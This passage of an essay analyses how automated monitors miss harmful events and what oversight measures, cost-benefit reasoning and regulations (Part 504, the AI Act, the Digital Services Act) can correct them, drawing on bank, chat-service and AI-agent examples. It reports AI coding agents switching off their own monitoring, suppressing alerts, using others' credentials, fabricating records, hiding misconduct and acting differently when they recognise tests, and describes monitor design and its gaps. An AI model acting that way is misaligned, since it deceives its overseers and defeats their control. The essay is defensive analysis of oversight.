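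The standard for judging such choices can be made fairly exact. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose the chat service lowered its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. On the bell-curve model, its detection rate would rise from 90% to about 93%. It would catch roughly three more dangerous conversations a day but raise 10,000 more false alarms. Reviewers would spend about 100 hours reading for each extra conversation caught, which would cost $4,000 at $40 an hour. If society values a life at $10 million, keeping the old threshold is negligent if more than about one in 2,500 of these extra catches would prevent a death.

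Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in 250 or one in 25,000, so the formula can't settle the question. It does show which facts the answer depends on. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people whose private conversations strangers would read for no good reason, and including that harm would raise B.

The strongest objection to blaming earlier choices is that the same reasoning could assign blame after any miss. Every threshold above zero lets something through, so after any disaster a lawyer can say that the threshold should have been lower. Hindsight also makes the miss look more avoidable, as it does when radiologists re-examine old mammograms. Tracing blame backwards may also never end, because the engineer who chose the threshold may have been as unaware of the danger as the reviewer was, and her ignorance would then have to be traced to a still earlier choice.

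A fair judgment of an operator's threshold depends partly on what the operator knew or could easily have learned at the time. Records of why it chose the threshold, and tests of what the threshold let through, give it evidence against a judgment made in hindsight. An operator with neither has little basis for objecting to such a judgment. Following common industry practice is a weak defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose then, but Judge Learned Hand's court still found the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

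Tracing responsibility for a miss back through earlier decisions often leads to a warning that somebody ignored or a test that somebody refused to pay for. When it doesn't, the miss may be nobody's fault, but more often several people each contributed a little. At a large company, one team chooses the threshold, another sets the budget for reviewers, and a third decides which systems the monitor covers. Each decision may look defensible on its own, even if together they leave a risk that nobody would have accepted. Holding the company responsible then makes more sense than searching for one guilty employee, because only the company was in a position to consider all the decisions together.

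Judging earlier choices also gives companies less reason to stay ignorant. If liability depends on what a company knew, it can protect itself by switching off its monitor. A negligence standard would require it to justify that decision, provided that the law recognises a duty of care to the people who were harmed. The parties in the Tumbler Ridge cases are still disputing that duty.

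## Oversight measures and the failures they correct

Operators that have to justify their choices often point to the people who review their monitor's decisions. Reviewing flags can correct false alarms, but correcting a miss requires looking at inputs that the monitor cleared or never received. At the chat service, even perfect reviewers would find only the 90 dangerous conversations that the monitor flags each day, because they never see the 10 that it clears.

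Operators have several ways to do that, and a few more to make sure someone acts on a correct flag. Laboratory experiments have tested the use of planted cases, but the evidence for most of the other measures is a handful of incidents and the operators' own accounts.

### An inventory of what the monitor does not see

An operator can list every channel that carries relevant activity and note which ones the monitor covers. This addresses the largest failure at TD Bank, where 92% of transactions never reached the software. Part 504, a rule from New York's financial regulator, similarly requires banks to identify every source of relevant data and make sure that the data reaches the monitor complete and accurate, according to the text published by Justia. Because a connected channel can still lose records on the way, a bank can compare the number of transactions in its ledger with the number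 the monitor scored.

An inventory takes mainly staff time, but it goes out of date whenever somebody launches a product. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an AI agent started a new deployment with monitoring turned off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A list that people update once a quarter would miss such deployments.

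The inventory doesn't address blind spots or make anyone close a known gap. TD Bank deliberately switched off its rules for large cash deposits, so somebody there knew about that gap. Part 504 helps by requiring a bank that finds an area in need of material improvement to document what it is doing about it and keep the document ready for the regulator. The bank would find it hard to plead ignorance later.

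### Alarms when the monitor stops

An absence of flags can mean that a monitor has stopped or that it has found nothing to flag. A stoppage would be obvious at the chat service, where an ordinary hour brings about 420 flags. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised only about 1,000 alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day. If they came at random times, about three hours in four would pass without an alert, so an hour without one would not cause concern. An operator with so few alerts could send a harmless test record through the monitor every few minutes and sound an alarm if no flag comes back.

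A test of a monitor should check that its alerts reach a person. In one incident that Help Net Security describes, a coding agent suppressed the alerts during ordinary engineering work. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received them. An alarm that checked only whether the monitor was running would not have gone off. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These records don't stop an agent from acting, but they help investigators work out what happened.

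OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The company intends to automatically terminate any workload that falls short, so a gap in monitoring would stop the work rather than let it continue unmonitored.

That is expensive but tolerable in a research cluster. A bank that froze every payment whenever its monitor failed would hurt all its customers, and it would probably do better to store the payments' records and screen them later. When people switch monitoring off deliberately, a cheaper fix is to give the exemption an expiry date. TD Bank's cash rules stayed off for about eleven years. If they had restarted after 30 days unless an executive renewed the exemption, keeping them off that long would have taken more than a hundred renewals.

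None of this helps with blind spots, because a monitor with a blind spot is running normally.

### A second monitor of a different kind

Running the same monitor a second time can correct random errors, but not errors it makes consistently. Language models' answers vary a little, but when Mahmud tested models repeatedly, they nearly always gave the same verdict, right or wrong.

A second monitor is more useful if it reliably catches what the first tends to miss, as the joint-miss formula implies. Buying it from another company may not ensure this. In Mahmud's tests, even the best trio of models from different companies, chosen after the results were known, beat the best single model by less than one percentage point. The task left little room for improvement, but the gain was still small for three times the work.

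A second monitor probably helps more if it looks at different evidence from the first. Some monitors of AI agents use activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than the text it writes. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) proposes using users' replies as evidence. A reasoning model reads conversations for signs in these replies that the AI did something wrong, then tries to diagnose the problem. The operator doesn't need a list of known failures, since an annoyed user can reveal one that nobody had thought of. But the method is likely to do badly when the user is happy with a harmful answer or never discovers the harm.

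The second monitor also has to receive the inputs that the first one cleared. If it receives only the flagged ones, then like the human reviewers it can remove false alarms but can't catch what the first monitor missed, and it may dismiss some real events too.

### A cheap screen and a random sample

Sending everything to a good second monitor can cost too much. In October 2026 OpenAI described a compromise it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Activation probes provide a cheap first screen. Their threshold is set low to catch as much as possible, despite the false alarms. A language model reviews what the probes flag, and more expensive automated investigators examine the cases that still look suspicious before a person gets an alert. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of unflagged traffic because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario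 TI. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the language model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

Suppose the chat service sent a random 5% of its cleared conversations to a second layer that never made a mistake. Each of the day's ten missed conversations would have a 5% chance of being checked, so the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

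Sampling prevents little harm directly, since 95% of the misses still get through. It is more useful for showing the operator what the first screen fails to catch. If all ten misses each day came from one blind spot, the sample would include an example after two and a half days on average, and the operator could then change the first screen to catch the rest. If the ten had nothing in common, each example found would help the operator fix much less.

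The sample would contain about 500,000 conversations a day, nearly 50 times as many as the monitor flags. Reading them would take about 2,100 people, so the second layer has to be software, and software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the sample, people would have to check about 500 false alarms a day to find one real miss every two days, or about 33 hours of work per miss. If it detected only half of what the first layer had missed, the daily chance of finding a miss would drop from 40% to 22%. If both layers had the same blind spot, the sample would never reveal it, and the operator might take the lack of discoveries as good news. People should therefore read at least a few of the conversations that both layers cleared.

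OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It made that estimate in August, before publishing the full design. There is little public evidence of how well the monitoring layers work. OpenAI says monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, but acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

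### Planted cases

Planting cases is an easy way to measure detection rates and to check that reviewers and responders do their jobs, but it only covers the kinds of event that somebody thought to plant.

Testers should check the reason given for each flag as well as count the flags. Mahmud had other language models judge whether each correct "buggy" verdict named the real defect, and 94% did. But Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy and correctly explained only 41%, so a test that counted only flags would have overrated it. Outside a test, a reviewer who investigated the stated reason and found no such defect might well dismiss a correct flag.

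AI agents are also hard to test because they may recognise the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite, that an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. A test of this kind can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

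OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. Any misbehaviour they provoke can be used to test whether the safeguards detect and contain it. Unlike a fixed set of planted cases, this method may find failures that nobody had written down. OpenAI gives examples of this misbehaviour, including using other people's credentials and fabricating records, but doesn't report how often its monitors caught it.

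### Written thresholds for action

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated some flags and then let them pass, so better detection would not have helped. A written rule might have, such as OpenAI's new requirement that responders pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. This makes pausing the default in such cases, whereas staff previously needed a reason to stop a run.

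The rule only works if someone is available to apply it, and at the time of the October description, only alerts about frontier training could wake a responder at any hour. An alert about other work could wait overnight or longer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI says a central control can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Urgent alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes, so nearly all of the remaining delay is the time they spend deciding.

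Automatic pauses will sometimes stop harmless work. OpenAI can probably accept that for a training run, but a hospital can't suspend a patient's treatment each time a sepsis alert goes unanswered.

The threshold can also be wrong, as OpenAI's criteria for police referrals may have been in the Tumbler Ridge case. A bad written rule is a kind of blind spot because it produces the same bad decision in every similar case. But others can read the rule and argue for changing it, which is harder to do with a reviewer's private judgement.

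### Outside testing

People who build a monitor test it for the failures they have thought of. Outsiders may think of others, and they have less to lose by reporting them. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to its systems and staff. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since patched some of them. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. In a similar exercise, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, and the company says it has fixed most of them.

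Both exercises found real problems in three weeks, so the method seems worth the time. It doesn't show how many problems remain, and the results go out of date when the operator changes the system. The public also learns less than the operator. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the summary the evaluators published, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

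Online platforms in the EU face a more formal outside test: independent audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms said about themselves.

Researchers can do some checking without special access. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the transparency reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 with 630 million "statements of reasons", the records that platforms must file for each moderation action. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands,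 which has 18 million residents.

Such comparisons expose careless reporting, and a platform that miscounts its users may also misreport its error rates. They are much less useful for finding misses, because a platform files a statement when it acts against a post or an account, so there is normally no statement to compare for a harmful post that its monitor cleared.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the Digital Services Act and Part 504 set different requirements relating to a monitor's errors.

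| | Whom it covers | What it requires | Main weakness for finding misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 504 | Banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters regulated by New York | Testing of the whole monitoring system, complete data, written alert procedures | No explicit duty to sample transactions that raised no alert |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People who can understand, override and stop the system | No explicit duty to show them what it cleared |
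| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries, with exemptions for small firms | Published indicators of accuracy and possible error | Platforms can report figures that leave out misses |

Part 504 comes closest to the measures described here. Banks must test the system from data input to program output, before and after they install it. They must also fund the programme and keep reviewing whether their rules and thresholds are still relevant, which TD Bank mostly failed to do. The rule took effect in 2017, and institutions must certify by 15 April each year that they complied in the previous year (WilmerHale, 2016). The regulator expects full compliance (Arnold & Porter, 2017). TD Bank has a national charter and was probably outside the rule, so its failures aren't evidence that the rule doesn't work.

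The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness is a weak remedy for automation complacency, since people in experiments have followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

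The article's strictest provision covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. The rule protects people the software wrongly matches, but it doesn't require anyone to look for wanted people the software missed. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They could hardly do this without examining some of the items the system cleared, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a sample. The article applies from December 2027 to some high-risk systems and from August 2028 to others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

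The Digital Services Act relies on complaints and on figures that platforms must publish. Davy thinks the law requires the wrong figures because its drafters began with what companies already published. A 2020 Commission questionnaire listed metrics very similar to those that became law. Yet in 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook had recommended publishing precision and recall, and Davy says platforms already calculate such figures for their own use.

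Appeals give outsiders some evidence of a monitor's errors, mainly its false alarms. Davy reports that in one quarter of late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more posts that broke no rules.

### The costs of wider monitoring

An operator can always reduce missed events by monitoring more, but the added monitoring usually finds less. Operators tend to start where they expect trouble, so the next channel will often have a lower base rate. Suppose the chat service adds a channel with another 10 million conversations a day, of which only 10 are dangerous. With the same error rates, the results would look like this:

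| | First channel | Added channel |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Reviewing time per dangerous conversation found | 3.7 hours | 37 hours |
| Reports about harmless people, if reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms | 100 of 190 | 100 of 109 |

The added channel catches nine additional dangerous conversations a day, but it doubles the reviewers' work and the number of harmless people reported to the police. That could still be worthwhile if the police only make a phone call and each catch has a good chance of saving a life. It looks much worse if they send armed officers. The people harmed by wrongful reports are also not the ones who benefit from the catches, so the operator can't decide whether the channel is worthwhile by adding up its own expenses.

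Random sampling reduces users' privacy even when every report is correct. Someone who has one conversation a day with the chat service would have about 18 a year sent to the second layer without any grounds for suspicion. Many users would probably tolerate software reading and discarding these conversations, but they might feel differently about a person reading them.

OpenAI monitors some outside use of its most capable models, but unlike cases from its internal traffic, these cases do not routinely go to its own reviewers. According to NDTV Profit, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, or alert a business customer's security team. This makes sense when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, since the user is likely to want to know, but it would not help with a threat like the one at Tumbler Ridge, where the user was the dangerous person.

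Acting on what a monitor finds can also make the monitor less useful. If training lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it. OpenAI says it has observed this, and it therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers its monitors. People can also learn to avoid detection, as when a depositor discovers that deposits of $9,500 are never questioned.

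Because every monitor will miss something, it sometimes takes less effort to limit what a missed event can do than to try to catch more of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible way to train frontier models at present is without live internet access, so that an agent can reach less if its misbehaviour goes unnoticed. TD Bank's cap on Zelle transfers worked in the same way, limiting how much a customer could move while the monitoring caught almost nothing, though perhaps nobody thought of the cap as a safeguard.
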